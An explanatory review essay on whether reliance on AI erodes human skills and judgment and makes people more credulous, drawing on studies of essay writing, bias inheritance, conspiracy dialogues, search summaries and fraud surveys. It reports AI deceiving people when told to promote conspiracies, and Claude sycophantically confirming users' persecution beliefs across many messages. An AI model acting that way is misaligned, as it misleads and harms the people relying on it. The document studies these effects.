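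Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise nearly every stage of the study. They calculate that it needed about 159 people. The original researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without making clear how they corrected for so many. Their paper also reports contradictory results for quoting in the fourth session, where people who switched from ChatGPT to writing alone do better in one place and worse in another. People who had used a search engine quoted their essays as well as people who had used nothing, which fits poorly with the idea that all outside help builds up cognitive debt.

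Even without these problems, the study would provide little evidence about judgment. People understandably struggle to quote sentences they did not write, and weaker brain connections during a task may mean only that the task was easier. Showing that the ChatGPT group had become worse writers would require evidence that their later unaided essays were worse than those of people who had always written alone.

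In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues about generative AI use, people who work with information reported putting less effort into critical thinking. Another 2025 survey, by Gerlich, linked the use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking through cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to do mental work. Liu and colleagues note that this evidence is largely correlational. People who dislike effortful thinking may take up AI more eagerly, in which case the weaker thinking came first. Self-reported effort also doesn't measure skill. Someone who checks an AI's draft instead of writing one may be thinking less about sentences because there are fewer to write.

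### Is losing a skill harmless if the AI stays available?

If AI does a task well and is always available, it may not matter that people can no longer do it alone, just as few people miss being able to work out square roots by hand. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call what happened "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. Doctors might spend less time watching for small polyps and more time making sure they see the whole bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable, working badly or misleading.

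The Polish data fit this idea in one respect. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, after the AI was introduced (0.063 per examination) as before (0.062). But there were only about 90 advanced adenomas in total, so a substantial change in either direction could have gone unnoticed. Nobody measured whether the doctors had become better at anything else.

A calculation with Rani's figures shows how much depends on availability. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the gain of 21.3 points with the chatbot and the loss of 15.3 points without it were both real and permanent. If someone checks a share *s* of their news with the chatbot, they come out ahead overall when

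21.3*s* > 15.3(1 − *s*),

which means when *s* is above about 42%. A professional fact-checker might well use AI that often. Someone scrolling through social media on a train probably asks about far fewer than four posts in ten, and would have to judge the rest with weakened skills.

Reliability is the harder condition to meet. Rani's chatbot used GPT-4o, an older model, and got 6 of 55 news items wrong. The researchers removed those six, so participants never had to notice a mistake. In a small trial beforehand, the same model judged every item correctly when it could search the web and see the picture, but only 43% when it could not search. Current models are better, but users still need some way to tell when a model lacks the information it needs. Bainbridge long ago described the same problem for plant operators, who had to step in when the machine failed.

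People also need some skills to use AI at all. Hamsa Bastani, in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, worries that students who use AI as a crutch won't build the basic skills they need to use it well later. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about fractions. A calculator can do them, but a student who doesn't understand them will struggle with algebra. This objection is strongest for children, who have no earlier skill to fall back on, while an accountant who stops doing long division loses very little.

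People have a good case for giving up a skill when the tool that replaces it rarely fails and its failures are obvious, as with a pocket calculator. The case is much weaker for giving up the ability to judge whether a source is reliable or an argument holds up, because people need that ability to decide whether to believe the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions the concern that people with weaker decision-making skills might oversee AI systems less well in critical sectors. It calls such wider effects highly speculative, and the studies so far give no reason to disagree.

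## Does using AI make people more credulous in general?

Someone who accepts a chatbot's answers many times a day, and rarely regrets it, may get into the habit of accepting what they're told. This habit could lower their epistemic vigilance towards other sources, so that they believe more false claims from colleagues, websites, officials and strangers. The closest experiments don't test this hypothesis directly. Some show that people pick up an AI's mistakes, and others show that AI can talk people out of false beliefs they got elsewhere.

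Using AI could make people more credulous in general if the habit of accepting its answers carried over to other sources, or if people got out of practice at checking claims. Rani and colleagues' month-long study of news judgments found suggestive but inconclusive evidence of the second. But people learn how reliable their sources are one at a time, which is a good reason to doubt that either effect occurs. Months of good answers from a chatbot give its user no evidence about whether a stranger on the phone is honest.

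### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could randomly assign some people to use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two or three months, and others to go without. They would then show everyone claims from sources other than AI, such as a neighbour's message, an unfamiliar website or a letter from the council. Half of the claims would be true, and participants would not know that the test concerned AI. The figures in this table are invented, but they show how the results would distinguish credulity from other effects.

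| Effect of using AI | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% |
| More credulous | 75% | 40% |
| Better at judging | 75% | 25% |
| More distrustful | 60% | 20% |

Researchers should also record how often people check a claim before deciding, because people could become less vigilant and still give the same answers if the false claims were easy to spot.

The experiment would be expensive, but its size would be manageable. If people's rates of accepting false claims have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 400 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 3 points. Keeping the second group away from AI for months would probably be harder than recruiting it.

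The claims would also need to be free of AI's influence, because AI's mistakes can reach people through other people. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model a news story with an AI credibility rating beside it and readers' verdicts underneath. If the AI is more accurate than a reader's own impression, a rational first reader follows the rating. Her verdict adds no new evidence, so the second reader follows the rating too, and a hundred agreeing verdicts contain no more evidence than the rating alone. Real readers followed the rating less closely than this, and on average gave the AI less weight than their own impressions. Still, people could come to believe more falsehoods from each other in this way without becoming more credulous.

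### Keeping an AI's mistakes after it is gone

People can keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. Some participants learned that mostly dark cells meant the patient was ill, and others learned that mostly light cells did. A fake AI suggested a diagnosis for each picture. In the first two experiments, it was correct for 50 of the 60 pictures but always wrong for those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

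The table shows how often people misdiagnosed these pictures in the two experiments that took the AI away, which had 199 and 197 participants.

| | Started with the AI | Started without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, first part | 35% (with AI) | 6% (no AI) |
| Experiment 2, second part | 18% (no AI) | 5% (no AI) |
| Experiment 3, first part | 37% (with AI) | 7% (no AI) |
| Experiment 3, second part | 33% (no AI) | 37% (with AI) |

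In Experiment 3, people who no longer had the AI made almost as many of its mistakes as people who were using it. On five new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which there was no right answer, they gave the diagnosis that matched the AI's bias 3.7 times on average, compared with 2.7 among people who had not yet used the AI.

Inheriting a bias like this is different from becoming credulous. People got 5% or less wrong on every other kind of picture, so they had not become careless about the task as a whole. They had apparently learned a slightly wrong rule, much as a pupil might learn a wrong date from a textbook and repeat it in an exam without becoming readier to believe strangers. Participants also had no chance to be credulous after the AI was gone, because nobody else was telling them anything.

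A small addition to the experiment would test more directly whether using AI makes people more credulous in general. In the second part, researchers could show both groups a human colleague's diagnoses, some of them wrong. If people who had used the AI followed more of the colleague's mistakes, including mistakes the AI had never made, their habit of accepting advice would have spread to another source. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) later found that people picked up less of the AI's bias if they had read a warning about AI errors. This suggests that how much of the bias people inherit depends partly on what they think of the particular AI they are using.

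Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, also found that people learn an AI's biases, although in most of their experiments people were still interacting with the AI when their bias was measured. In one, 50 people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and then saw an AI's answer. The AI answered "more sad" about 65% of the time, when the correct figure was 50%. Participants' own "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% before they saw any of the AI's answers to 61.4% in the last block of trials with it. They were not simply copying the AI, because they answered before seeing its answer for the same faces. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such shift.

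People also learned from an accurate AI. When participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. People seem to learn from an AI whether it is right or wrong, as they do from any other source.

Only one of Glickman and Sharot's main experiments tested people after they had stopped seeing the AI's output. Participants picked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after looking at pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that depicted 85% of financial managers as white men. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%, but barely changed among people who looked at abstract patterns instead. The second test came right after the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot say they don't know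 how long such effects last. The pictures shifted a stereotype, but the experiment did not test whether people became more willing to believe other sources.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known experiments on this question found that conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. If using AI made people more credulous in general, the conversations might have been expected to increase it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds by answering that evidence, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. The conversations lasted about eight minutes and lowered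 belief by roughly 20%. The first of the two studies followed participants up two months later, and the effect was just as large.

These figures are about the same after a correction to the data. The journal *Science* issued an expression of concern in 2026 after the researchers found inconsistencies in their data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In a summary for the journal's publisher, Meagan Phelan lists uneven screening of participants and extra rows of data added by a coding error. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The reduction in belief is still about 20% and still lasts two months.

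The result most relevant to general credulity comes from people's ratings of 15 other conspiracy theories, which most of the conversations did not touch. In the original analysis, average belief in these fell by 3.1 points out of 100 among people who had discussed their own theory with the AI, and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. These conversations had made people a little less willing to believe claims from elsewhere. However, all 15 theories were false, so the fall could reflect either better judgment or more doubt about everything.

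True conspiracies offer a way to tell these apart. In 1.2% of cases, the participant had named something that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. The AI did not detectably lower belief in these true conspiracies, but the margin of error covered about 90 points of a 100-point scale, so the result offers little reassurance.

People may have changed their minds because they deferred to a machine. That would be a warning sign even though the AI was nearly always right (a fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims true). In *Just the Facts*, a follow-up from November, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this by removing one feature of the conversations at a time. Study 1 had 1,290 believers talk to GPT-4, and Study 2 had 903 talk to GPT-5.2.

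| | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **Study 1** | |
| Original conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Study 2** | |
| Original conversation | 14.6 |
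| One message instead of a conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI still told people that their theory was false, and used more stories and appeals to empathy, but the effect was only about a third as large. Study 1 could have missed smaller differences, because each comparison was likely to detect only a loss of more than half the original effect. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a separate experiment with 955 people, in which the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human.

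Costello and colleagues pooled data from 2,594 people in Study 2 and the two 2024 experiments and found that the effect was about 2 points larger for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Among people with low trust (one standard deviation below average), it was still 10.7 points. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the data, but the pattern makes sense, because people can rarely check an AI's facts during a conversation and those who trust it have more reason to accept them. The researchers measured trust before the conversation and didn't assign it at random, so the result doesn't show whether using AI makes people more trusting.

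Convincing inventions can also look like facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The AI argued either for or against the theory, and could lie. It could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. People whose AI had promoted the conspiracy found the AI more informative, and trusted AI more afterward, than people whose AI had argued against it.

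Arguing against a conspiracy produced more of the very large changes of mind than arguing for one, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for one. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 nearly always refused to promote them. Together, the conspiracy experiments suggest that people respond to what looks like good evidence, so the effect on their beliefs depends heavily on whether the AI is honest. The experiments are poor evidence about habits because they tested a single conversation rather than months of daily use.

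### Could AI make people doubt everything instead?

As AI-made text and pictures spread, people might become too suspicious instead of too trusting. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested a mild version of this with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines, half of them true. Journalists wrote some of the headlines and ChatGPT wrote others, and in some conditions a label marked headlines as AI-generated.

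Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false, and whether AI or a person had written it. In signal detection terms, the label moved people's criterion without improving their sensitivity. The effect was small. In the first study, the label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.7 percentage points on average, while labelling false headlines as false lowered them by 9.3. Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's headlines as slightly more accurate than the journalists' versions of the same stories.

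People doubted the labelled headlines because they assumed AI had produced the whole article unsupervised. When the researchers explained that a journalist had written it and AI had only polished the style, the label had no detectable effect.

However, people who saw AI labels trusted unlabelled headlines as much as people who saw no labels did, and their trust in news and journalists did not change. This is evidence that doubt about labelled headlines does not become general distrust, at least after a few minutes of reading headlines. It also fits the idea that people judge each source separately, which would make general credulity less likely too. But Altay and Gilardi cite other research in which telling people about deepfakes (realistic fake videos) made them more likely to think real videos were fake. Distrust may spread more easily when people cannot tell which items deserve it.

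### Are people hard to fool?

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are not gullible. In his account, they compare what they hear with what they already believe, weigh the reasons they are given, and judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. They usually don't change their minds unless these checks give them a reason to. In experiments on advice, people typically move less than halfway towards an adviser's estimate, even when the adviser knows as much as they do. Propaganda and political advertising also change fewer minds than most people suppose. Mercier concludes that people more often go wrong by rejecting truths than by accepting falsehoods.

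Mercier accepts that many people profess absurd beliefs, but thinks they often hold them loosely. Many Americans said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was holding abused children. One man went there with a gun, but almost everyone else did little or nothing. Mercier thinks people often endorse a conspiracy theory to show which side they are on. In the conspiracy experiments, people responded more to evidence than to empty persuasion, as he would expect. But if their beliefs had mainly been a way to show loyalty, a few minutes of counterevidence should not have weakened them for two months.

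The defences Mercier describes work less well against a source that is usually right. People catch few errors by comparing answers with their own beliefs when they ask about things they know little about. Weighing the reasons doesn't help much if the AI has invented the facts behind them. A chatbot with a good record and no obvious motive to lie also passes the check on its competence and goodwill. A false answer can therefore get through even when a person's vigilance is working normally. Most people who disagreed with Jones and colleagues' AI gave way in their first conversation with it, so they were much less stubborn than Mercier's account suggests.

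Mercier's claim that people reject more truths than they accept falsehoods can still be true of AI, but for a less comforting reason, which is that an accurate chatbot gives people few falsehoods to accept. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who consulted the chatbot rejected about 7% of its right answers and accepted about 80% of its wrong ones. If they treated a chatbot that is right 95% of the time in the same way, then out of every 100 answers they would reject about seven true ones (95 × 0.073) and accept about four false ones (5 × 0.798). They would still catch only one error in five. At these rates, people would reject more truths than they accepted falsehoods with any chatbot that is right more than about 92% of the time.

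Mercier's argument that people judge each speaker's competence and motives gives little reason to expect them to catch wrong answers from AI itself. It gives more reason to doubt that credulity will spread, since people who judge speakers this way should not trust a salesman more because their chatbot is accurate. If trust does spread, it will probably first reach sources that resemble the chatbot, such as a less reliable chatbot from another company or a website written in the same fluent style.

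## Is AI replacing the other sources people depend on for knowledge?

Few people have given up their other sources for AI. Only about one person in a hundred calls it their main source of news, and those who get news from chatbots tend to follow the news closely anyway. AI has changed web search more. Search engines now often put an AI summary above the pages it draws on, and many people read the summary without opening a page.

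### What people use AI for

Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots, including 24% who used them every day. Many more people used them to search for information than to get medical advice (20% of all adults) or news (13%). More adults said they read AI summaries in search results (60%) than used chatbots. These figures don't show whether people had stopped using other sources, since someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may still see a doctor.

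The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of the *Digital News Report 2026*, found that the share of people who used chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year. The report draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The rise was mostly because of growth in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe, and Press Gazette reports that there was no rise in Britain or the United States. In a 2025 Pew poll reported in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 36% of Americans said they turned first to their preferred news organisation for breaking news, 28% to a search engine and 1% to a chatbot.

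People mostly seem to use chatbots in addition to their other news sources. Among people who followed the news most intensively, 18% used chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those who got news once a day. Of those who got news from chatbots, 42% asked follow-up questions, the most common use, and a third asked whether a news source was reliable. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to trust news from chatbots (44% compared with 17%), either because good answers had earned their trust or because people who already trusted AI were quicker to try it.

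### Fewer visits to the original pages

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, which Google calls an AI Overview.

| After visiting a Google results page | With an AI Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a search result | 8% | 15% |
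| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1% of visits. Google shows overviews more often for long queries and questions, which people might treat differently, but the differences remained after the researchers adjusted for this. They counted a session as over if someone left the browser for at least five seconds, so they could not tell people who had found an answer from people who had given up.

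A field experiment gives better evidence that the summaries cause the drop in clicks. As Agarwal and Sen explain in ProMarket, more than 1,000 people installed a browser extension in early 2026 that removed AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group. Over two weeks, an overview reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%. People searched as often as before. They were no more satisfied with their searches, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026).

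AI is not the only reason searches end without a click. UCLA Anderson Review reports that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to a website, but people in the study by Chapekis and colleagues rarely clicked on a result even when there was no AI summary. Many searches, such as one for a shop's opening hours, don't require a source.

For harder questions, people who read only the summary may not notice that its sources disagree or that one of them is a company selling the product. Hu and colleagues, cited by Chapekis and colleagues, audited searches about baby care and pregnancy and found an AI Overview on 84% of results pages. The overviews gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings.

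Across 27 markets, 9% of survey respondents used chatbots for news, and nearly half of those users (4% of all respondents) said they always or often clicked through to the original story. People who clicked through from chatbots were more likely than those who clicked through from search engines to say they wanted to verify the news. But people may overestimate how often they check, and those who use chatbots for news are unusually interested in news.

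Fewer visits could also weaken the sources that AI relies on. Someone in the chain must have the evidence, as Hardwig argues, so a chatbot that summarises a court case depends on a reporter having attended it. UCLA Anderson Review notes that Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff. Google introduced AI Overviews only in 2024, so other causes may have contributed. The effect may also vary between sites. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), a study of Wikipedia, contrasts its results with evidence that AI Overviews increased engagement on Reddit.

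### Distorted beliefs in 1.5 million conversations

Traffic figures don't show what people end up believing. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, or in which a person handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. A small Claude model first filtered out conversations where these problems were very unlikely, such as most coding requests. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the potential for each problem as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic gives the example of someone with common symptoms who fears a rare disease. If Claude points out that many conditions cause those symptoms and suggests seeing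 a doctor, the potential for distorted beliefs is "none". If it confirms the diagnosis without caveats, the potential is "severe".

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely.

| Rated severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential for distorted value judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
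| Potential for distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Amplifying factor: the user is vulnerable, for example in a crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Amplifying factor: emotional attachment to the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Amplifying factor: dependence on the AI to get through the day | 1 in 2,500 |
| Amplifying factor: treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

In mild cases, people treated the AI as an authority by telling it "you're the expert on this". In more serious cases, they called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The more severe any of the four factors was, the more often the researchers found potential for distortion.

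The rate of 1 in 1,300 depends on how Claude distinguished moderate cases from severe ones. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A conversation that people rated moderate and Claude rated severe would count as agreement, and moderate cases were about five times as common as severe ones.

A conversation with the potential to distort someone's beliefs may not do so, because the person may leave unconvinced or check the claim elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief, such as telling Claude "you've opened my eyes" or acting on a false claim. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. Some of these people ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. The researchers think the true rate is probably higher, because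 people who act on a false belief may never come back to mention it.

Claude more often confirmed what people already suspected than invented something new. In some of the severe cases, it agreed over dozens of messages that family members or government agencies were persecuting the user. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

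Users did not seem to notice the problem. Among conversations they chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for it got a thumbs-up more often than average, even when users appeared to have acted on a false belief. But users who had acted on the AI's advice about a personal decision, often by sending a message it had written, rated those conversations worse than average, and some said they regretted what they had done.

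This is rare evidence from outside the laboratory that people accept false claims from AI. Even at this low rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. But the study did not compare AI with other sources, and a friend or an online forum might have confirmed the same suspicions, perhaps more often. It also covered only single conversations, so it could not show whether anyone became more credulous over time.

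### Belief offloading

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe how an AI's suggestion can become a lasting belief. They set three conditions:

1. The person comes to believe something at least partly because of what the AI wrote.
2. They act on the belief or reason from it.
3. The belief lasts and keeps guiding them in new situations.

In one example, someone asks a chatbot to help word a message to their partner about a problem. The chatbot helps, but adds that the partner has been immature. The user concludes that their partner doesn't respect them, starts an argument, and later makes other decisions about the relationship based on that belief. Getting help with the wording was ordinary cognitive offloading, but the user also adopted the chatbot's view of their partner, which was belief offloading.

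Guingrich and colleagues also distinguish offloading from delegation, in which a person asks the AI to collect the arguments but makes up their own mind. Their paper is conceptual and has no data on how often either happens. They first require all three conditions for offloading but later allow that the first two may be enough. This inconsistency matters for measuring belief offloading, because a single conversation can't show whether a belief lasts.

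Some researchers argue that offloading a belief to an AI differs from believing a person because a person passes on a belief they already hold, whereas an AI generates or frames a claim that the user would not have arrived at alone. This distinction does not always hold. A doctor who makes a diagnosis also produces a claim that the patient would not have reached alone, and a chatbot that gives a train time only passes on what someone else recorded. Belief offloading is also not necessarily a mistake. Someone who learns from a chatbot that too much paracetamol damages the liver, and is careful with it for the rest of their life, would seem to meet all three conditions for belief offloading.

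Beliefs about which sources are reliable lead to other beliefs. If a chatbot persuades someone that a website is reliable, that person may then accept hundreds of the website's claims without asking the chatbot about any of them. A third of the people who get news from chatbots already ask them to judge sources. One bad answer about a source could do more damage than one wrong fact. In this way, reliance on AI can affect trust in other sources without making people more credulous in general.

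### Can a chatbot testify?

Philosophers call it testimony when one person tells another that something is so. The speaker vouches for the claim, and the listener can blame them if they lied or were careless. People trust an instrument such as a thermometer without anyone vouching for each reading, because they have reason to think the readings follow the temperature. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can testify as a person does or is an instrument that its users read.

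Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models can't form beliefs, which would mean the models can't vouch for anything. A model repeatedly picks a likely next piece of text, which they compare to a random walk across a network of words. They claim that nothing in this process distinguishes true sentences from false ones. They call the result "epistemia", a feeling of knowing something without having judged it.

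Their claim about the process is too strong, since Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities contain information about when the models are likely to be wrong. That finding doesn't show that a model has beliefs or can take responsibility for a claim, as testimony in the full sense seems to require.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, argues that AI's effect on people's knowledge matters more than whether AI has justified beliefs or intends to communicate as people do, both of which some philosophers deny. The paper draws on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, a system that is reliably accurate can give answers worth believing even if it understands nothing.

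This seems right for someone deciding whether to believe an answer, because on either view they need evidence about how reliable the chatbot is. But unlike an instrument such as a thermometer, a sycophantic chatbot may change its answer to suit the user. The company behind it also decides which topics it avoids and which sources it prefers. Users therefore have reason to ask whose interests shape the answer, as people normally do with speakers.

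### When many people depend on one source

People who ask the same chatbot may all get the same mistake, while people who ask different doctors or friends get different ones. Chatbot use is already fairly concentrated, as 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and 24% use Gemini, the next most popular.

Suppose 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right 60% of the time. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in 1785. If all 101 people instead repeat the answer of one AI that is right 90% of the time, each person becomes much more accurate, but the majority is right only 90% of the time.

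When the independent majority is wrong, more than 40 people will almost always still have the right answer, so anyone who looks at the votes can see that the question is in doubt. That sign of doubt is missing if everyone repeats the AI, because they all give the same wrong answer when it makes a mistake.

The majority can lose much of its advantage even if only some people repeat the AI. In this table, the others judge independently and are right 60% of the time, as before.

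| People who repeat the AI, out of 101 | Majority right when the AI is wrong | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 21 | about 29% | 93% |
| 41 | almost never | 90% |
| 101 | never | 90% |

With 41 people repeating the AI, it decides nearly every vote, because the other 60 rarely agree strongly enough to outvote it.

A good AI could still be worth relying on. One that was right 99% of the time would be right more often than the independent crowd, and each person would be better informed too. Using several AIs would also help. If the 101 people split about equally among three AIs that were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right 97% of the time. But real chatbots learn from much of the same text, so they probably share many of their mistakes.

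The example also overstates how accurate the crowd would be. People without AI read the same newspapers and fall for the same misconceptions, so their mistakes are not independent. A large crowd also helps only if its members are right more often than not. People working alone got 45.8% of Shaw and Nave's puzzles right. If 101 people each independently had that chance of solving a puzzle, a majority would solve it only about 20% of the time.

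### Models of cascades and feedback

The example leaves out that people also see each other's answers, which Lu and colleagues' model of news ratings includes. In the model, if readers consider the shared AI rating at least as accurate as their own first impressions, they all follow it. Otherwise, early readers sometimes contradict it, and their verdicts influence later readers.

Suppose each reader's own impression is right 70% of the time. If everyone follows the AI, the group is right exactly when the AI is. If readers treat the AI as weaker evidence than their own impressions, the group is right 89% of the time when the AI is right and 62% of the time when it is wrong. Following the AI is better only if the AI is right more than about 84.5% of the time. The threshold is higher if spreading a falsehood does more harm than missing a truth.

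Lu and colleagues compared the model with data from an earlier experiment, in which 480 groups of 11 people judged news stories in turn, two-thirds of them with an AI rating. The AI was right 75% of the time and people's own first impressions only about 51.5%, so a perfectly rational reader would have copied the AI. The average reader gave the AI's rating about half as much weight as their own impression, but as much weight as the verdicts of three to six earlier readers. A minority relied on the AI enough to follow it whatever they thought. Most people in this experiment therefore did not defer to the AI enough to produce the unanimous errors in the example. In simulations, showing different readers ratings from different AIs kept the group better informed.

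*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) models a feedback loop between people and AI. In this loop, people who rely on AI think less for themselves and write less original text, so AI companies have worse text to train their next systems on, and people then rely on those systems. The paper describes three possible outcomes: people, text and AI all improve together, they settle at a steady level, or human thinking and the quality of text decline.

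The equation for human thinking ability, *H*, shows how much the model assumes:

change in *H* = *a*(1 − *u*) − *buH* + *r*

Here *u* is the share of mental work that people hand to AI, *r* is outside help such as education, *a* sets how fast ability grows with practice, and *b* sets how fast it fades with reliance. Without outside help, ability (*H*) settles at *a*(1 − *u*) ÷ *bu*, so if people go from handing over a quarter of their mental work to handing over half, their ability eventually falls by two-thirds. The model isn't evidence for this decline, because it is built on the assumption that relying on AI reduces ability. The evidence cited for that assumption includes Kosmyna's essay study and the Google memory experiments, neither of which shows that people's thinking ability declines.

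Wu and colleagues also claim that reliance has a tipping point, beyond which the healthy state becomes unstable. The equations in their simulation do not support this. For any fixed level of reliance above zero, they have a single stable outcome, which gets gradually worse as reliance increases. Wu and colleagues call the model conceptual and say they have not validated it against data.

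## Is there evidence that trusting AI leads to more crime?

There is no good evidence so far that trusting AI leads to more crime. People who suspect a link may have any of three things in mind:

- People who trust AI become easier to defraud.
- An AI encourages or reassures someone who then commits an offence.
- Criminals use AI to deceive their victims.

Most of the evidence is about criminals who use AI. Their crimes aren't an effect of relying on AI, because the victims may never have used a chatbot.

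### Are people who trust AI easier to defraud?

Daily Sabah's *Believing AI content increases risk of online scams* (2026) reported that online fraud is up to five times as common among "users who trust AI-generated content" as among other people. The figure comes from a survey of 9,500 adults in 11 European countries, which the polling company Opinium carried out for Visa in August and September 2025. According to Visa's *How AI is Reshaping Online Fraud* (2025), 62% of people who had mistaken AI-generated content for real had fallen for a scam, compared with 13% of other people.

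Daily Sabah's wording changes the finding. Someone who mistakes an AI-generated picture for a photograph doesn't know that AI made it, and may never have used a chatbot, so the mistake is weak evidence of whether they trust AI.

Visa also published separate results for Britain and for Ireland, and the news agency BTA reported those for Bulgaria. The table shows how many people had fallen for a scam.

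| | Had mistaken AI content for real | Had not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 countries | 62% | 13% | 4.8 |
| Britain | 70% | 8% | 8.8 |
| Ireland | 73% | 12% | 6.1 |
| Bulgaria | 58% | 16% | 3.6 |

According to the headline of Visa's British press release, mistaking fake posts for real ones "makes consumers nine times more likely to be scammed". A survey like Visa's can't show that one caused the other. People who spend hours a day on social media see more AI fakes and more scams, and this alone could produce a large difference. Suppose half of a population are heavy users, of whom 80% have believed a fake and 60% have fallen for a scam. Among light users, the figures are 10% and 5%. Suppose also that within each group, people who have believed a fake are no more likely than the rest to have fallen for a scam. Then overall, 54% of those who have believed a fake have fallen for a scam,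 compared with 15% of the others. These two percentages are close to the real ones for Bulgaria, although believing a fake doesn't make anyone in this invented example more likely to be scammed.

The scam may also come first. Someone who loses money to a fake celebrity advert may learn only afterwards that AI made it. They will then truthfully tell a pollster that they once mistook AI content for real, so the survey counts the same event twice, once as a scam and once as a mistake about AI content.

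People can also report only the mistakes they know about. In Britain, 44% said they had believed something and later discovered that it was an AI fake, but anyone who never found out would count as not having been fooled. Falling for a scam is a loose category too. If the 70% who had fallen for one are 70% of that 44%, then about 31% of the whole British sample had done so. But according to a footnote in the release, only 104 of the 2,000 people surveyed, or 5%, had lost money in their latest scam within the past year. Older scams may explain some of this gap. Visa also used the release to promote its fraud protection, so it had an interest in an alarming figure.

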